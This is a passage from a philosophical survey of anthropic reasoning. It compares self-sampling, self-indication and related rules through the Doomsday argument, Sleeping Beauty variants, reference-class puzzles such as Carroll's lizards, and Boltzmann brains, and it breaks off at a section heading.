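In Isaacs and colleagues' version, Earth is the only inhabited planet, and a device has a known one-in-a-million chance of destroying all life on it in the year 2200. If the device fails, humanity is sure to last a billion years and colonize the universe. You know who you are and the date, so one center in each world fits your evidence. Suppose the long future contains a billion times as many observers. Under self-sampling, your center's share of the long world's probability is then a billion times smaller than its share of the short world's. The odds that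 the device will go off rise from about 1,000,000 to 1 against to about 1,000 to 1 in favor, although you have learned nothing new about the device.

The astronomer Lacki (2021), in *The Noonday Argument*, gives a version that needs no device. Let T be the total number of people who will ever live, and suppose your place in the order of births is a random draw from all T places, so each has probability 1/T. If your prior for T is also proportional to 1/T, a common choice for a quantity of unknown scale, your updated probability is proportional to 1/T². The probability that the total will reach T is then roughly the number of births so far divided by T. With 109 billion births so far, the total has about a 1 in 10 chance of reaching 1.09 trillion, and about a one in a billion chance of reaching 10²⁰, a figure Lacki cites for the population of a galaxy-wide society at a single time.

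Self-sampling also affects credences about ordinary coins. Dogramaci and colleagues add a Sunday center to Sleeping Beauty, before the toss. The heads world now has two centers with probability 1/4 each, and the tails world has three with 1/6 each. On Sunday, Beauty knows that it is Sunday, so her credence in heads is

(1/4) / (1/4 + 1/6) = 3/5.

Before anyone has tossed a fair coin, she is 60% confident that it will land heads. When she wakes later in the week, her credence in tails is 4/7, compared with 1/2 in the version without a Sunday center. Her answer therefore depends on the number of centers outside the experiment.

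Lacki thinks self-sampling leads to solipsism, the view that yours is the only mind. Suppose you start with a credence of one in a billion in solipsism, and the alternative is that 100 billion people have existed. You are certain to be you if nobody else exists, but if the others are real, your chance of being you is only 1 in 100 billion. The odds are then about 100 to 1 for solipsism. But Lacki also points out that a lone mind might have had the experiences of any of those 100 billion people. If each possibility is equally likely, your particular experiences are as improbable on solipsism as on the alternative, so they don't favor solipsism.

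Dogramaci and colleagues report that self-samplers sometimes defend their view by pointing out that the examples contain unrealistically few observers. If a million other observers exist however Beauty's coin lands, her odds for heads on Sunday are 1,000,003 to 1,000,002. Similarly, in the doomsday device example, suppose other planets hold a trillion times as many observers as humanity will have produced by 2200. A billionfold increase in the human population would then raise the total number of observers by only a tenth of a percent, and the odds of doom by about the same amount. Barlow also finds that thirders and halfers draw nearly the same conclusions about systems with many observers and many independent parts, and notes that multiverse models usually fit this description.

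But this defense works only if the background population is about the same on both hypotheses. Suppose the question is whether civilizations in general die young. Every planet's population then depends on the answer, and people who live early in their civilization's history make up a far larger share of all observers if civilizations die young. A self-sampler who knows she lives early would again have strong evidence for extinction.

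### The Presumptuous Philosopher

Self-indication removes all these effects. With the doomsday device, your existence favors the long future by a factor of a billion, and learning your place in history favors the short one by the same factor, so your credence that the device will go off stays at one in a million. On Sunday, Beauty's center has the same probability after heads as after tails, so her credence in heads is 1/2.

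The boost for large worlds doesn't always cancel. Self-indication multiplies the odds between two worlds by the ratio of how many observers in each have your evidence. With the device, each world contains one such observer, but in cosmology a larger world may contain many more. Isaacs and colleagues compare a single universe with a trillion independent universes of the same kind. The expected number of people with your evidence is a trillion times greater in the multiverse, so the odds shift toward it by a factor of a trillion.

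This is the Presumptuous Philosopher objection, named after an example of Bostrom's. It seems presumptuous for a philosopher to be almost certain that a larger universe is the real one before anyone has made observations to check. Barlow notes that thirders' methods, with some plausible extensions, lead to certainty that the universe is infinite.

Dorr and Arntzenius apply the objection to the open question of how hard it is for intelligent life to evolve in a typical solar system. If space is finite but very large, different answers imply hugely different numbers of observers. A strong bias toward large populations would make you confident that intelligent life evolves easily and that the average galaxy has many inhabited solar systems, even though we have met no aliens. Dorr and Arntzenius call this absurd, because the hypothesis that life is much rarer is also perfectly reasonable given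 what we know.

The bias can also make it very hard to change your mind. Lacki imagines an immortal Beauty who wakes on a trillion days if the coin lands tails and on one day if it lands heads. Suppose that the experimenters always tell her the truth after heads, and that after tails they lie on only one awakening in a million. When they tell her the coin landed heads, self-indication still leaves her with odds of a million to one for tails.

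Isaacs and colleagues mildly defend treating your existence as evidence of a large population. They find it fairly natural, since the more people there are, the more likely it may seem that you would be one of them. They dislike the result but don't think that should be decisive. Lacki adds that the Doomsday argument is presumptuous in the opposite direction, since it gives extreme certainty that distant populations don't exist. He also complains that nobody starts out thinking a galactic future is 10²⁰ times more likely than extinction in 2100 and then returns to even odds on learning the date. This complaint has less force against an ur-prior, because an ur-prior was never anyone's opinion.

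The better defense, I think, would be that the presumption and the sensible credences about coins have a common source.

In the Incubator, an occupant of cell 1 can consider heads and tails equally likely only if she was nearly certain of heads before she saw her cell number. Anyone who rejects that earlier near-certainty has to explain why her later credence in heads should differ from the coin's chance of landing heads.

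### Counting only whether someone has your evidence

A third rule, compartmentalized conditionalization, builds on the relevance-limiting thesis, which counts only evidence of the "someone" form. Under this rule, you discard every world where nobody has your evidence. You then divide each remaining world's whole probability among the observers in it who have your evidence, and rescale the total to 1.

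Isaacs and colleagues compare the three rules using an example with three equally probable worlds. World 1 contains one person, in a black room. World 2 contains one person, in a white room. World 3 contains two people in black rooms and one in a white room. You find yourself in a black room, which rules out world 2. Your credence in world 3 should be 2/5 under self-sampling, 2/3 under self-indication and 1/2 under compartmentalized conditionalization. In the Incubator, compartmentalized conditionalization gives heads a probability of 1/2 both before and after you see that you are in cell 1, because someone is in cell 1 either way.

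The rule has strange effects even in small worlds. Suppose there is an even chance that you are alone or that one other person exists in a separate room, and everyone who exists tosses a fair coin. Before you look, your credence that you are alone is 1/2. If your coin lands heads, your evidence is that someone saw heads, which has probability 1/2 if you are alone and 3/4 if you aren't. Your credence that you are alone falls to 2/5. It would also have fallen to 2/5 if you had seen tails, so you could have predicted the change before you looked.

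In large worlds, the rule makes detailed everyday evidence support enormous universes. Isaacs and colleagues use Jorge Luis Borges's imaginary library, which contains every possible 410-page book in a certain format. You start with a credence of one in a million that there are 10¹⁰⁰ universes instead of one, and you read one of the library's random-looking books. It is extremely unlikely that anyone in a single universe would read exactly that text, but nearly 10¹⁰⁰ times likelier that someone in the multiverse would. Reading that book, or equally a history of the Napoleonic wars, should raise your credence in the multiverse to within about one part in 10⁹⁴ of certainty.

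This happens because people can observe that there are brown horses but can't observe that there are no blue horses anywhere. Evidence about what exists somewhere therefore tends to favor larger worlds and almost never counts against them. In the case of the physical constant, the same restriction stopped anyone from learning which theory was true. Dorr and Arntzenius point out that the rule both favors theories with huge populations and prevents you from using experiments to choose among them.

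Self-indication gives the multiverse just as large a boost in the library case, but the boost comes from the number of observers, and the details of the book add nothing. You can also still learn from experiments, because it matters how many observers get each result. A model by Isaacs and colleagues shows the difference. There is either one universe or a multiverse of n universes. Each universe independently has a probability p of containing one observer and otherwise contains none. An observer has a probability q of being in a black room, and you are in one. The table gives the factor by which this multiplies the odds of the multiverse, with n = 4 and q = 1/4:

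| Rule | General formula | Every universe has an observer (p = 1) | Observers are rare (p = 1/10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compartmentalized conditionalization | (1 − (1 − pq)ⁿ) / pq | 2.7 | 3.8 |
| Self-indication | n | 4 | 4 |
| Self-sampling | (1 − (1 − p)ⁿ) / p | 1 | 3.4 |

Only the top formula contains q, so the color of the room matters only under compartmentalized conditionalization. The last column represents fine-tuning, the apparent fact that a universe with laws like ours is very unlikely to support life. All three rules favor the multiverse in that column. Self-indication, however, favors it just as strongly without fine-tuning, which the philosopher Roger White raised as an objection to this kind of reasoning.

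### The Noonday Argument

Lacki looks for a way to learn from experiments in large worlds without either the Doomsday argument or the Presumptuous Philosopher. His title refers to a parody of J. Richard Gott's popular form of the Doomsday argument. Gott reasons that we probably don't live at the very beginning or end of history, because that would be strange. Lacki imagines a teacher who thinks it would be strange to live in the exact middle. Since 109 billion people have been born so far, the teacher is 95% confident that either fewer than 98 billion or more than 119 billion people are still to be born.

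If our place in history is a uniform random draw, the teacher's statistics are as sound as Gott's, and you could make a similar argument about any other point. So the impression that some position would be "strange" can't support a conclusion about the future. The parody doesn't undermine the version based on birth order, because that version's force comes from the factor 1/T, which penalizes large populations wherever in history you are.

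Lacki's own proposal, Fine Graining with Auxiliary Indexicals, gives you one set of credences about what the physical world is like and, for each physical hypothesis, a separate set about where you would be if it were true. Learning your position directly changes only the credences about position. To test a physical hypothesis, you have to restate your evidence in the third person, as in "Mary is the 109 billionth human".

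You can still learn from evidence in the ordinary way because he splits each theory into detailed versions that specify who observes what. Suppose an urn contains either one ball or ten numbered balls, with equal probability. At a conference, 100 people each draw a ball and put it back, and you draw ball 1. Someone was almost certain to draw ball 1 under either theory. But the ten-ball theory has 10¹⁰⁰ detailed versions, one for each way the named people could draw, and you draw ball 1 in only a tenth of them. Your credence in ten balls therefore falls from 1/2 to 1/11, as it would if you had drawn alone.

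The Doomsday argument has no similar effect. Someone with your memories and knowledge of history could only have been born at about this point, whether humanity's future is long or short. Mary is therefore as likely to be the 109 billionth human on one hypothesis as on the other. In one version of Sleeping Beauty, the experimenters choose a one-day or a two-day run by a process Beauty doesn't know. She gives each run a credence of 1/2 on waking, and learning that it is Monday doesn't change this. Lacki contrasts this with a version where the two-day run includes only one awakening, on either day. Learning that it is Monday then raises her credence in the one-day run to 2/3, because in the two-day run they might not have woken her on Monday.

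The proposal depends on a disputable choice of labels. In an infinite universe, exact copies of you make every possible observation, so a third-person description of you no longer picks out one person. Lacki allows us to call our planet "Earth 1" and to treat what happens on Earth 1 as a physical fact. But if Beauty could call the present day "day 1" in the same way, learning that day 1 is a Monday would favor the one-day run, and the Doomsday argument would return. He rules this out because the two runs contain different numbers of awakenings, and because the two-day theory fixes what happens on each day. These differences are real, but they don't obviously make "today" a worse label than "our Earth".

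Repeating the experiment causes a further difficulty. If there are many runs and about half last one day, then about a third of all awakenings happen in one-day runs, so Beauty's credence that she is in one should be about 1/3. Lacki admits that her credence then depends, oddly, on whether there is a multiverse in which the experiment happens many times.

### What it takes to trust a fair coin

Dogramaci and colleagues show that some of these costs don't depend on the details of any particular rule. They consider two claims about an ur-prior, where Q is any qualitative proposition and e is any total state of experience:

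- **Existence irrelevance:** Pr(Q given I exist) = Pr(Q given somebody exists).
- **Evidence irrelevance:** Pr(Q given I have e) = Pr(Q given somebody has e).

Self-sampling satisfies only existence irrelevance, compartmentalized conditionalization satisfies only evidence irrelevance, and self-indication satisfies neither. No rule in this list satisfies both, and Dogramaci and colleagues prove that no regular prior (one that gives every center nonzero probability) can.

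Their proof uses two worlds. The first contains one person, who sees red. The second contains two people, one who sees red and one who sees blue. Existence irrelevance requires the null center to have the same share of each world, because otherwise "I exist" would favor the world where the null center's share is smaller. The person who sees blue must have some share of the second world, so the person who sees red has a smaller share there than in the first. "I see red" therefore favors the first world, but "Somebody sees red" is true in both and favors neither, so evidence irrelevance fails.

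The other result concerns chance. Dogramaci and colleagues prove that a regular ur-prior violates both irrelevance claims if it gives the outcomes of a fair coin toss equal probability, both unconditionally and conditional on your being at a particular time before the toss.

Their argument about existence returns to Sleeping Beauty. The experimenters wake her on Monday whatever the result, so they can toss the coin on Monday night. The Monday centers in the two worlds must therefore have equal probability. The tails world also has a Tuesday center, which has some probability too. Since the two worlds have equal total probability, the null center must have more probability in the heads world than in the tails world. "I exist" therefore favors tails, even though somebody was certain to exist.

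For evidence irrelevance, suppose that a center sees green on Monday and that a coin toss that night decides what the later centers see. After heads, the Tuesday center sees green and the Wednesday center sees red. After tails, both see red. Some center sees green either way, so evidence irrelevance requires "I see green" to leave the probability of heads at 1/2. The green centers must then have the same total probability in each world. Monday and Tuesday share that total in the heads world, while Monday has all of it in the tails world. Given that it is Monday, tails is therefore more probable than heads, even though the coin has not been tossed yet.

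Both results assume a prior of a certain form, and the second also assumes that the ur-prior matches the chances before you take your existence into account. Dogramaci and colleagues show what happens without that second assumption. Conditioning the self-indication prior for the Incubator on "I exist" gives each of the 101 remaining centers probability 1/101, so the heads world has probability 100/101 and the tails world 1/101. If this distribution is the ur-prior, with no null centers, each world's probability is divided equally among its observers, as self-sampling requires, but your credence in heads after learning that you are in cell 1 is still 1/2.

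Dorr and Arntzenius think this is the better way to build in a bias toward large populations, although they reject the bias itself. If your probability of existing had to rise in proportion to the population, it would eventually exceed 1, whereas worlds can be weighted in proportion to their populations as long as the weights add up to 1. Someone who shares Schwarz's doubts about null centers can therefore keep the thirder's credences, but only with an ur-prior that gives a fair coin's outcomes unequal probabilities whenever they lead to different numbers of observers.

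## Which kinds of body and mind count as someone you might have been

Self-sampling and self-indication both count observers, so you can't apply either rule until you decide which beings to count. Philosophers call this the reference class problem, after the "reference class" in Bostrom's version of self-sampling. *Beyond Mediocrity* (2023), a paper on how common life is, points out that we are living organisms, intelligent observers and inhabitants of a planet with a particular chemistry, and each description gives us a different set of beings to compare ourselves with.

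Which beings you count as someone you might have been affects what you can learn from your own body. Having two arms and two legs counts against a theory that predicts many differently shaped aliens only if you might have been one of those aliens.

### Lizards and Jovians

The physicist Sean Carroll objects to the idea that you could learn whether aliens exist just by noticing that you are human. Dorr and Arntzenius quote his example from his 2010 book *From Eternity to Here*, in which two theories of the universe differ only in whether 10 trillion intelligent lizards live on a planet orbiting the star Tau Ceti. Most people would say that we don't have enough information to choose between the theories. But suppose the only other observers are about 8 billion humans, and you are equally likely to be any observer. Your probability of being human is then about 1 in 1,250 if the lizards exist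 and 1 if they don't, so you could all but rule out the lizards without looking at Tau Ceti.

Dorr and Arntzenius reply that the result depends on who else exists. If both theories also include 5 quadrillion observers elsewhere, and agree on how many of them are like you, the lizards lower the share of observers like you by only about 0.2 percent. The example is persuasive only if lizards make up a large part of the population.

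Hartle and Srednicki made this objection earlier, in *Are We Typical?* (2007), using the example of intelligent beings in Jupiter's atmosphere. Carroll adds numbers in *Why Boltzmann Brains Are Bad* (2017). Suppose we conclude from biochemistry that life had a 50 percent chance of arising on Jupiter, and that if it did, there are now 10¹² intelligent Jovians. If the only other intelligent beings are about 7 billion humans, your being human lowers the probability that Jovians exist from 50 percent to about 0.7 percent, even though the biochemistry hasn't changed.

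Let H be the number of humans and J the number of Jovians. The disputed step multiplies a theory's probability for these numbers by H/(H + J), the chance that a random intelligent being in the solar system is human. Hartle and Srednicki reject this factor because nobody made a random draw. They would compare theories only by how probable each makes the number of humans we have counted, whatever the number of Jovians. They add that both of them are human, so treating them as two random draws would require squaring the factor, which is plainly wrong.

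This last point is an objection to a literal lottery but not to a prior, since once you know that you are human, it's no surprise that your coauthor is human too. Hartle and Srednicki's own rule has a serious drawback, because it makes two theories indistinguishable whenever both make it certain that someone has our data. The same restriction stopped anyone from measuring a physical constant in a very large universe. *Typicality, Freak Observers and the Anthropic Principle of Existence* (2007) proposes counting only whether observers exist, not how many there are, which seems to lead to the same difficulty. Garriga and Vilenkin, in *Prediction and explanation in the multiverse* (2007), note that self-indication would also cancel the evidence against the Jovians, but it brings back the Presumptuous Philosopher problem.

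### What the name of a star tells you

Schwarz, in *Self-locating priors, primary intensions, and cosmological measures*, shares Carroll's intuition but thinks it is compatible with regarding yourself as a random observer. A name like "Tau Ceti" picks out a star by its relation to us. If you point at a distant star and call it Psi, the hypothesis that trillions of lizards live near Psi amounts to the hypothesis that they live somewhere other than where you are. If that is true, you are unlikely to be a lizard even if nearly all observers are lizards, so finding that you are human is no evidence against it. A theory that uses "us", "here" or the name of any object we have named may already contain information about who we are.

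I think this mostly changes where the penalty applies. Suppose a world with 1,250 lizards per human and a world with only the humans are equally probable in the ur-prior, and each world's probability is split equally among its observers. Before you check what kind of body you have, "there are lizards, and they live somewhere else" is about 1,250 times less probable than "there are only humans".

You could avoid this by giving the two claims equal priors, and Schwarz holds that priors should be about centers from the start. But if each lizard then gets as much probability as each human, the lizard world as a whole becomes about 1,250 times as probable as the other, which is self-indication's bias toward large populations.

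### Six toes and extra base pairs

Dorr and Arntzenius answer Carroll with four theories that don't name any star. On T0, human-like life has a tiny chance of evolving in any solar system, and when it does, the creatures are likely to have five toes on each foot and DNA with two base pairs, as we do. The other theories keep this chance for creatures like us and add a kind of life that is 10,000 times as likely to evolve:

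- **T1:** lizard-like creatures.
- **T2:** human-like creatures with six toes on each foot.
- **T3:** human-like creatures whose DNA uses three or more base pairs.

The theories are equally simple, and the number of solar systems is finite but very large. PROPORTION sets your prior for having a property equal to that property's expected share of observer-time. Under this rule, having the body you have is strong evidence for T0 over each of the other theories, by a factor of about 10,000 if all these creatures live equally long and in equally large populations.

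For T3, this seems right. If people had known about T0 and T3 before anyone had studied human DNA, the discovery that we have two base pairs would have strongly favored T0. T2 seems different only because we have always known how many toes we have. But Dorr and Arntzenius argue that the order in which we get evidence shouldn't affect what we believe once we have all of it. They then ask whether T1 is special because of the lizards' scales, cold blood, social structures or senses. They suspect that as we fill in the details, T1 will stop looking importantly different from T2.

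Pereira (2017), in *An Anthropic Argument against the Future Existence of Superintelligent Artificial Intelligence*, argues that you can reason as if you were a random observer without believing that anything picked your identity at random. He is replying to the objection that a thing can only be itself, and that nobody looks at a sheep and says it could have been a cow. The same reply could be made to the similar objection that you could have had six toes but could not have been a lizard. That objection also seems to rule out too much. If you couldn't have been a lizard, you presumably couldn't have had a different genetic chemistry either, and then your DNA would be no evidence against T3.

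The remaining difference that might matter is in the mind. If the lizards think and feel much as we do, their scales seem no more relevant than an extra toe. If their mental lives are deeply unlike ours, it is unclear whether they are observers, and PROPORTION gives no definite result until someone decides whether they are.

Some choices of what to count are clearly wrong. Dorr and Arntzenius consider counting only five-toed bipeds. You would then have to be certain, whatever your evidence, that you were a five-toed biped if any existed, so counting your toes could never help you choose between T0 and T2. They also consider counting every living being and every rock. Being alive would then be strong evidence for worlds with few rocks per living being. If one world has one rock per living being and another has a million, the odds would shift by a factor of about 500,000 toward the first, although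 nobody thinks you can infer how many rocks there are from being alive.

### How much a lizard counts

Between including the lizards and excluding them, you can give them an observerhood weight, a number w that says how much a lizard counts compared with a human. On T1, there are 10,000 lizards for every human-like creature, so the probability of finding yourself human is

1 / (1 + 10,000w).

On T0, it is 1. The table shows the effect of looking in the mirror if you started with equal credences in T0 and T1:

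| Weight of a lizard (w) | Probability of being human on T1 | Credence in T1 after the mirror |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/10,001 | 1/10,002 |
| 0.001 | 1/11 | 1/12 |
| 0.0001 | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| 0 | 1 | 1/2 |

Reducing the weight moderately makes little difference. At w = 0.5, the probability of being human on T1 is still only 1/5,001. A weight of 0.0001 removes most of the effect here, but a theory with a billion lizards per human would need a far smaller one, so no fixed weight above zero answers Carroll's objection for every theory.

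Dorr and Arntzenius suggest degrees of observerhood like these, but they also suggest averaging several priors that each use a different definition of "observer". The two methods can give very different results. Suppose half of your prior comes from a function that counts lizards fully and half from one that excludes them, and both functions give T1 the same probability. The probability of being human on T1 is then

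(1/2 × 1/10,001) + (1/2 × 1),

which is just over 1/2. Your credence in T1 falls from 1/2 to about 1/3, and adding more lizards to the theory can never make the mirror count against it by more than a factor of 2. Being unsure whether lizards count is therefore much less damaging to T1 than being sure that they count half as much as humans.

Averaging has the odd effect that, if T1 is true, seeing that you are human puts nearly all the remaining weight on the function that excludes lizards, as if you had discovered that lizards don't count. Srednicki and Hartle have proposed testing such assumptions about who we might be alongside physical theories. Azhar (2018), in *Testing typicality in multiverse cosmology*, applied this idea to simple multiverse models and found that when the theory and the assumption both vary, assuming typicality does not always make our data most probable.

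In *Resolving the observer reference class problem in cosmology*, Friederich (2018) objects that there is nothing here to test. A coin has a true bias that we can estimate by tossing it, but there is no true probability distribution over who you are. If several distributions seem reasonable, he would average them into a single prior and update that. This is also a sensible way to read Dorr and Arntzenius's average. The functions in it are used to build a prior, and a shift in their weights is not a discovery about lizards.

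### A line at consciousness

The most natural sharp line to draw is between conscious beings and everything else. Brandon Carter, the physicist who introduced the term "anthropic principle", preferred a line based on similarity. In *Anthropic principle in cosmology*, he spreads the prior evenly over all observers "sufficiently comparable with ourselves", which leaves open how similar they have to be. In *Anthropic interpretation of quantum theory*, he instead assigns weights to individual perceptions, including those of observers who may be very different from us.

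Standish (2008), in *Ants are not Conscious*, takes the class of all conscious animals on Earth and tries to work out from our own case which animals are in it. He estimates that the number of animals of body mass m is proportional to m^(−3/2). If every animal above some minimum mass counts equally, the probability of weighing more than 10 kg is

(10 kg / minimum mass)^(−1/2).

If all animals weighing at least a tenth of a milligram, which is within the range of ants, were conscious, the chance of being one that weighs more than 10 kg would be 1 in 10,000. Since we do weigh more than 10 kg, Standish concludes with 99 percent confidence that not all animals of ant size and above are conscious. For mammals, his confidence is only about 90 percent, which he considers too weak to draw a conclusion.

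Standish also discusses an objection he calls the Chinese paradox. He lives in Australia, which has about one-fiftieth of China's population, so his argument seems to imply, absurdly, that Chinese people aren't conscious. He replies that the chance of being Chinese is only about 20 percent, so not being Chinese is unsurprising, and that there are so many mid-sized countries that being Australian isn't unusual either. The same reply can't explain why we aren't small animals if they are conscious, because they outnumber large ones by far too much.

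The conclusion about ants depends on giving every animal equal weight in the prior. Suppose, for illustration, that an animal's weight in the prior grew with the square root of its body mass. Each tenfold range of body mass would then have the same total weight. There are 11 such ranges from a tenth of a milligram to ten tonnes, and 3 of them are above 10 kg, so the probability of having a body mass above 10 kg would be 3/11, or about 27 percent. Our size would be almost no evidence about whether ants are conscious. Standish allows that his argument may be about which animals belong in the reference class and not about consciousness.

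Pereira defends similar weights, based on the size of a mind instead of a body. If every conscious being counts equally, an animal goes from no weight to full weight as soon as it is even faintly conscious. Pereira avoids this jump by making weight proportional to the amount of conscious experience. He compares this to saying that water is more typical of the Earth's surface than land because there is more of it, even though there are more countries than oceans.

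His proposal creates a new version of Carroll's problem, because it gives minds larger than ours weights above 1. Pereira argues that if humans ever built superintelligent AI, such systems would eventually have most of the conscious experience, and that we should therefore expect humans never to build it. A skeptic about armchair reasoning has as much reason to reject this conclusion as to reject Carroll's about the lizards.

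Tomasik, in *Anthropics without Reference Classes*, doubts that any line separates observers from everything else, or that there is a sharply defined quantity to measure. He thinks "conscious" is a label that our brains put on some physical processes, and he asks whether a program that prints one of its own variables, an arrow pointing at itself, or two mirrors facing each other would count as an observer. He could accept a vague boundary in a rough calculation but not in a fundamental theory.

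Dorr and Arntzenius agree that there is no sharp line but are less troubled by this. They compare observerhood to simplicity, which scientists use to choose between theories even though it is also hard to define. They would adjust the definition until it fits our judgments about clear cases and let reasonable people disagree about the rest. If Carroll's lizards are alien enough, a reasonable person may give them a low weight or none.

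### Reference classes that change during a life

Bostrom allows the reference class to depend on the observer-moment that is doing the reasoning. In *Observation Selection Theory*, a chapter of his 2002 book *Anthropic Bias*, he gives a formula, the observation equation, that works with any choice of class. Let e be your evidence and h a hypothesis. In plain notation, the equation is

P(h given e) = (1/γ) × sum of P(w) / n(w).

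The sum runs over every possible observer-moment that has evidence e and for which h is true. For each one, P(w) is the prior probability of its world, and n(w) is the number of observer-moments in that world that belong to your reference class. The constant γ makes the probabilities add up to 1. It is the same sum taken over all possible observer-moments with evidence e, whether or not h is true.

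Bostrom applies it to a variant of the Incubator. If a fair coin lands heads, the machine creates two observers, one with a black beard and one with a white beard. If it lands tails, the machine creates only the one with the black beard. Each observer spends an hour in the dark and then an hour with the lights on and a mirror. Each of these hours counts as one observer-moment, so there are four after heads and two after tails.

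You see a black beard. If your reference class includes all the observer-moments, heads contributes (1/2)/4 = 1/8 and tails contributes (1/2)/2 = 1/4, so your credence in heads is 1/3. If the class includes only observer-moments that have seen a black beard, each world has one, so both outcomes contribute 1/2 and your credence in heads is 1/2. Bostrom prefers narrower classes like this one because they avoid the Doomsday argument.

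The drawback is that you no longer follow your own earlier reasoning. In the dark, you thought that if your beard was black, tails had a probability of 2/3. When the lights come on and you see that your beard is black, you give tails a probability of 1/2. Bostrom replies that you have also lost the information that you are in the first hour. That is true, but you knew all along that the second hour would come, and it is hard to see how its arrival could be evidence about the coin.

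Bostrom also shows that the class can't be as narrow as possible. His example has the same structure as the case of the three people and the colored lights, with beards in place of lights. If everyone is in the class, the equation again gives a credence of 2/3 to the theory on which your beard color is more common. If the class contains only observer-moments indistinguishable from yours, that credence stays at 1/2, because each theory guarantees that someone has your evidence. By the same reasoning, looking in a mirror could never help you decide between theories that each guarantee this.

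Bostrom therefore wants a class of observer-moments that are "relevantly similar", and he suspects that some subjective choice will always remain. Under his equation, the probability of being human on T1 is 1/10,001 if the lizards are relevantly similar to you and 1 if they aren't, but the equation doesn't determine whether they are.

The unit to count, civilizations or individuals, is also open to choice. Garriga and Vilenkin imagine equal numbers of large and small civilizations, each with one astronomer whose measurement will reveal its size. Before measuring, an astronomer should assign a probability of 1/2 to living in a large civilization, because there are equally many astronomers in each kind. If the large civilizations have ten times as many citizens, an ordinary citizen should assign 10/11. Garriga and Vilenkin think both are right, because the astronomer and the citizen know different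 things about who they are. But a cosmologist who speaks for a whole civilization still has to decide which unit to count.

### New evidence and old evidence

Laboratories can usually ignore all this. Dorr and Arntzenius derive a rule from PROPORTION that they call PROPORTIONAL UPDATE. Let E be the evidence you had before an experiment and E+ the evidence you have after it, and let H be a hypothesis about what the world contains on which the total amount of observer-time is finite. Your new credence that you have a property F, given H, should be

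(expected share of E-time that is both F and E+) / (expected share of E-time that is E+).

Here "E-time" means the total time that anyone spends with evidence E. For each hypothesis H, you use your old credences given H to calculate the expected share of E-time that is E+. To compare two hypotheses, you multiply their old odds by the ratio of their expected shares.

The word "observer" doesn't appear in these formulas because of how the shares multiply. The share of observer-time with evidence E+ is the share with evidence E multiplied by the share of E-time with evidence E+. The first factor has already affected your old credences, so only the second is new. It involves only beings who had your old evidence, and they are therefore observers on any definition you could accept.

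Suppose you know that you are human-like with five toes, and you give theories T0 and T3 even odds. You then learn that your DNA has two base pairs. Under T0, everyone with your old evidence has two, but under T3 only 1 in 10,001 does, so the odds become 10,001 to 1 in favor of T0. These odds are the same whether or not lizards and rocks count as someone you might have been, because no lizard or rock had your old evidence.

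Garriga and Vilenkin use a similar idea to answer the question "Should chimpanzees be included?" To predict the result of an experiment, they take the class of all observers with identical information and find what fraction of them gets each result. They also want to explain facts we already know, such as the small value of the cosmological constant, which governs the accelerating expansion of the universe. To do this, they set aside our measurement of it and widen the class to all "human-like" observers who got the same values as we did for other constants, so which creatures count depends on what "human-like" means.

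Having a human body is old evidence of the same kind, so there is no earlier credence to update. Someone who gives lizards full weight starts, as a human, with a credence of 1/10,002 in T1, and someone who excludes them starts with 1/2. If both then see something through a telescope that is 100 times as probable on T1 as on T0, the first person's credence rises to about 1 percent and the second's to about 99 percent. They agree about the telescope evidence, so the gap comes from their disagreement over whether to count lizards. Dorr and Arntzenius care about which credences are reasonable now as well as how credences should change, so they think the question remains even if we accept PROPORTIONAL UPDATE.

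Friederich tries to determine which observers count by looking at what you know. Under his background information constraint, the reference class includes exactly those observers you could be, given your background information and the theory you are testing. This is less strict than requiring identical information. Prisoners in a dungeon, for instance, have different memories but can still treat one another's cells as equally likely to be their own. He recommends equal probabilities only when the background information doesn't favor any of the candidates.

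In the Jupiter example, the constraint excludes the Jovians, because you already know that you are human. Friederich concludes that being human gives you no reason to prefer the theory without Jovians. But if your background information includes your species, the probabilities of the two theories given that information should already reflect any evidence your species provides, so the calculation shows only that you shouldn't count that evidence twice.

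You could instead leave your species out of the background information. Friederich accepts that the reference class may then include Jovians, and that being human may be evidence against their existence. But he doubts that we can reliably leave our species out, since it is unclear whether someone who doesn't know her species should still know the results from particle accelerators that humans built. He also thinks we have little idea how probable Jovians would be given so little information. These are good reasons to distrust an exact figure such as 0.7 percent. They also apply to the ur-prior, which leaves out all background information. Friederich himself sets aside known facts when he wants a multiverse theory to explain the cosmological constant.

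*Apocalypse Now?* (2016) suggests setting information aside gradually. If amnesia made you forget your country of birth, you would weight each country by its number of births. The paper extends this reasoning from humans to observers on other worlds. The extension is easy to follow for toes and base pairs, because you can imagine forgetting how many you have, and it may even work for scales. It is much harder to follow for a creature whose senses and thoughts are deeply unlike ours, because if you had forgotten enough to be unsure whether you had such a mind, you might no longer be able to ask the question.

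## Giving less weight to observers who are deceived

Two beings can have exactly the same experiences even though one is right about nearly everything and the other is wrong. Some theories that cosmologists take seriously imply that vast numbers of the second kind exist. On these theories, the universe is so large in space and time that random fluctuations repeatedly produce almost any finite arrangement of matter. A few of these arrangements are conscious, at least briefly. Physicists call them Boltzmann brains, after Ludwig Boltzmann, who imagined a fixed set of particles interacting forever and coming arbitrarily close to every possible state. Most Boltzmann brains would have jumbled experiences, but in a large enough universe, some would by chance be duplicates of you, with your memories and your impression of reading this page.

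Elga (2025), in *Boltzmann brains and cognitive instability*, sets out the threat in two steps. First, scientific evidence makes it reasonable to take seriously a theory on which most centers with your evidence belong to Boltzmann brains. Second, center indifference gives all those centers equal probability, so if the theory is true, you are probably a Boltzmann brain.

You could resist the first step by holding that consciousness requires an evolutionary past, which random matter lacks. Or you could count your actual dealings with phones and tables as part of your evidence, since no Boltzmann brain has had any. Elga sets both replies aside without rejecting them, but notes that they may face the same problem again if a larger fluctuation produces a whole region with long-lived inhabitants.

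According to a draft paper by Dogramaci and colleagues, you have two options left. You can believe that you are an ordinary person and reject the theory, although the usual scientific methods support it, or you can believe that you are massively deceived. Believing that you are deceived doesn't commit you to thinking you are a Boltzmann brain, because if you distrust your memories, you also have little reason to trust the cosmology you remember learning. You might instead be insane and the only person with your evidence.

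A theory on which most people with your evidence live in computer simulations would present the same choice. Dogramaci and colleagues add a case in which engineers are close to being able to keep brains in vats and give them lifelike experiences. Someone who accepts center indifference and is sure she isn't deceived may have to be confident that the project will stall or that humanity will end first, however well the work is going.

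Rejecting one cosmological theory may be less drastic than it sounds. In a preprint, Maggiani (2025) argues that our evidence is compatible with many deeper descriptions of the universe, and that the way evidence bears on those descriptions already dissolves the skeptical problem.

### Is the belief self-defeating?

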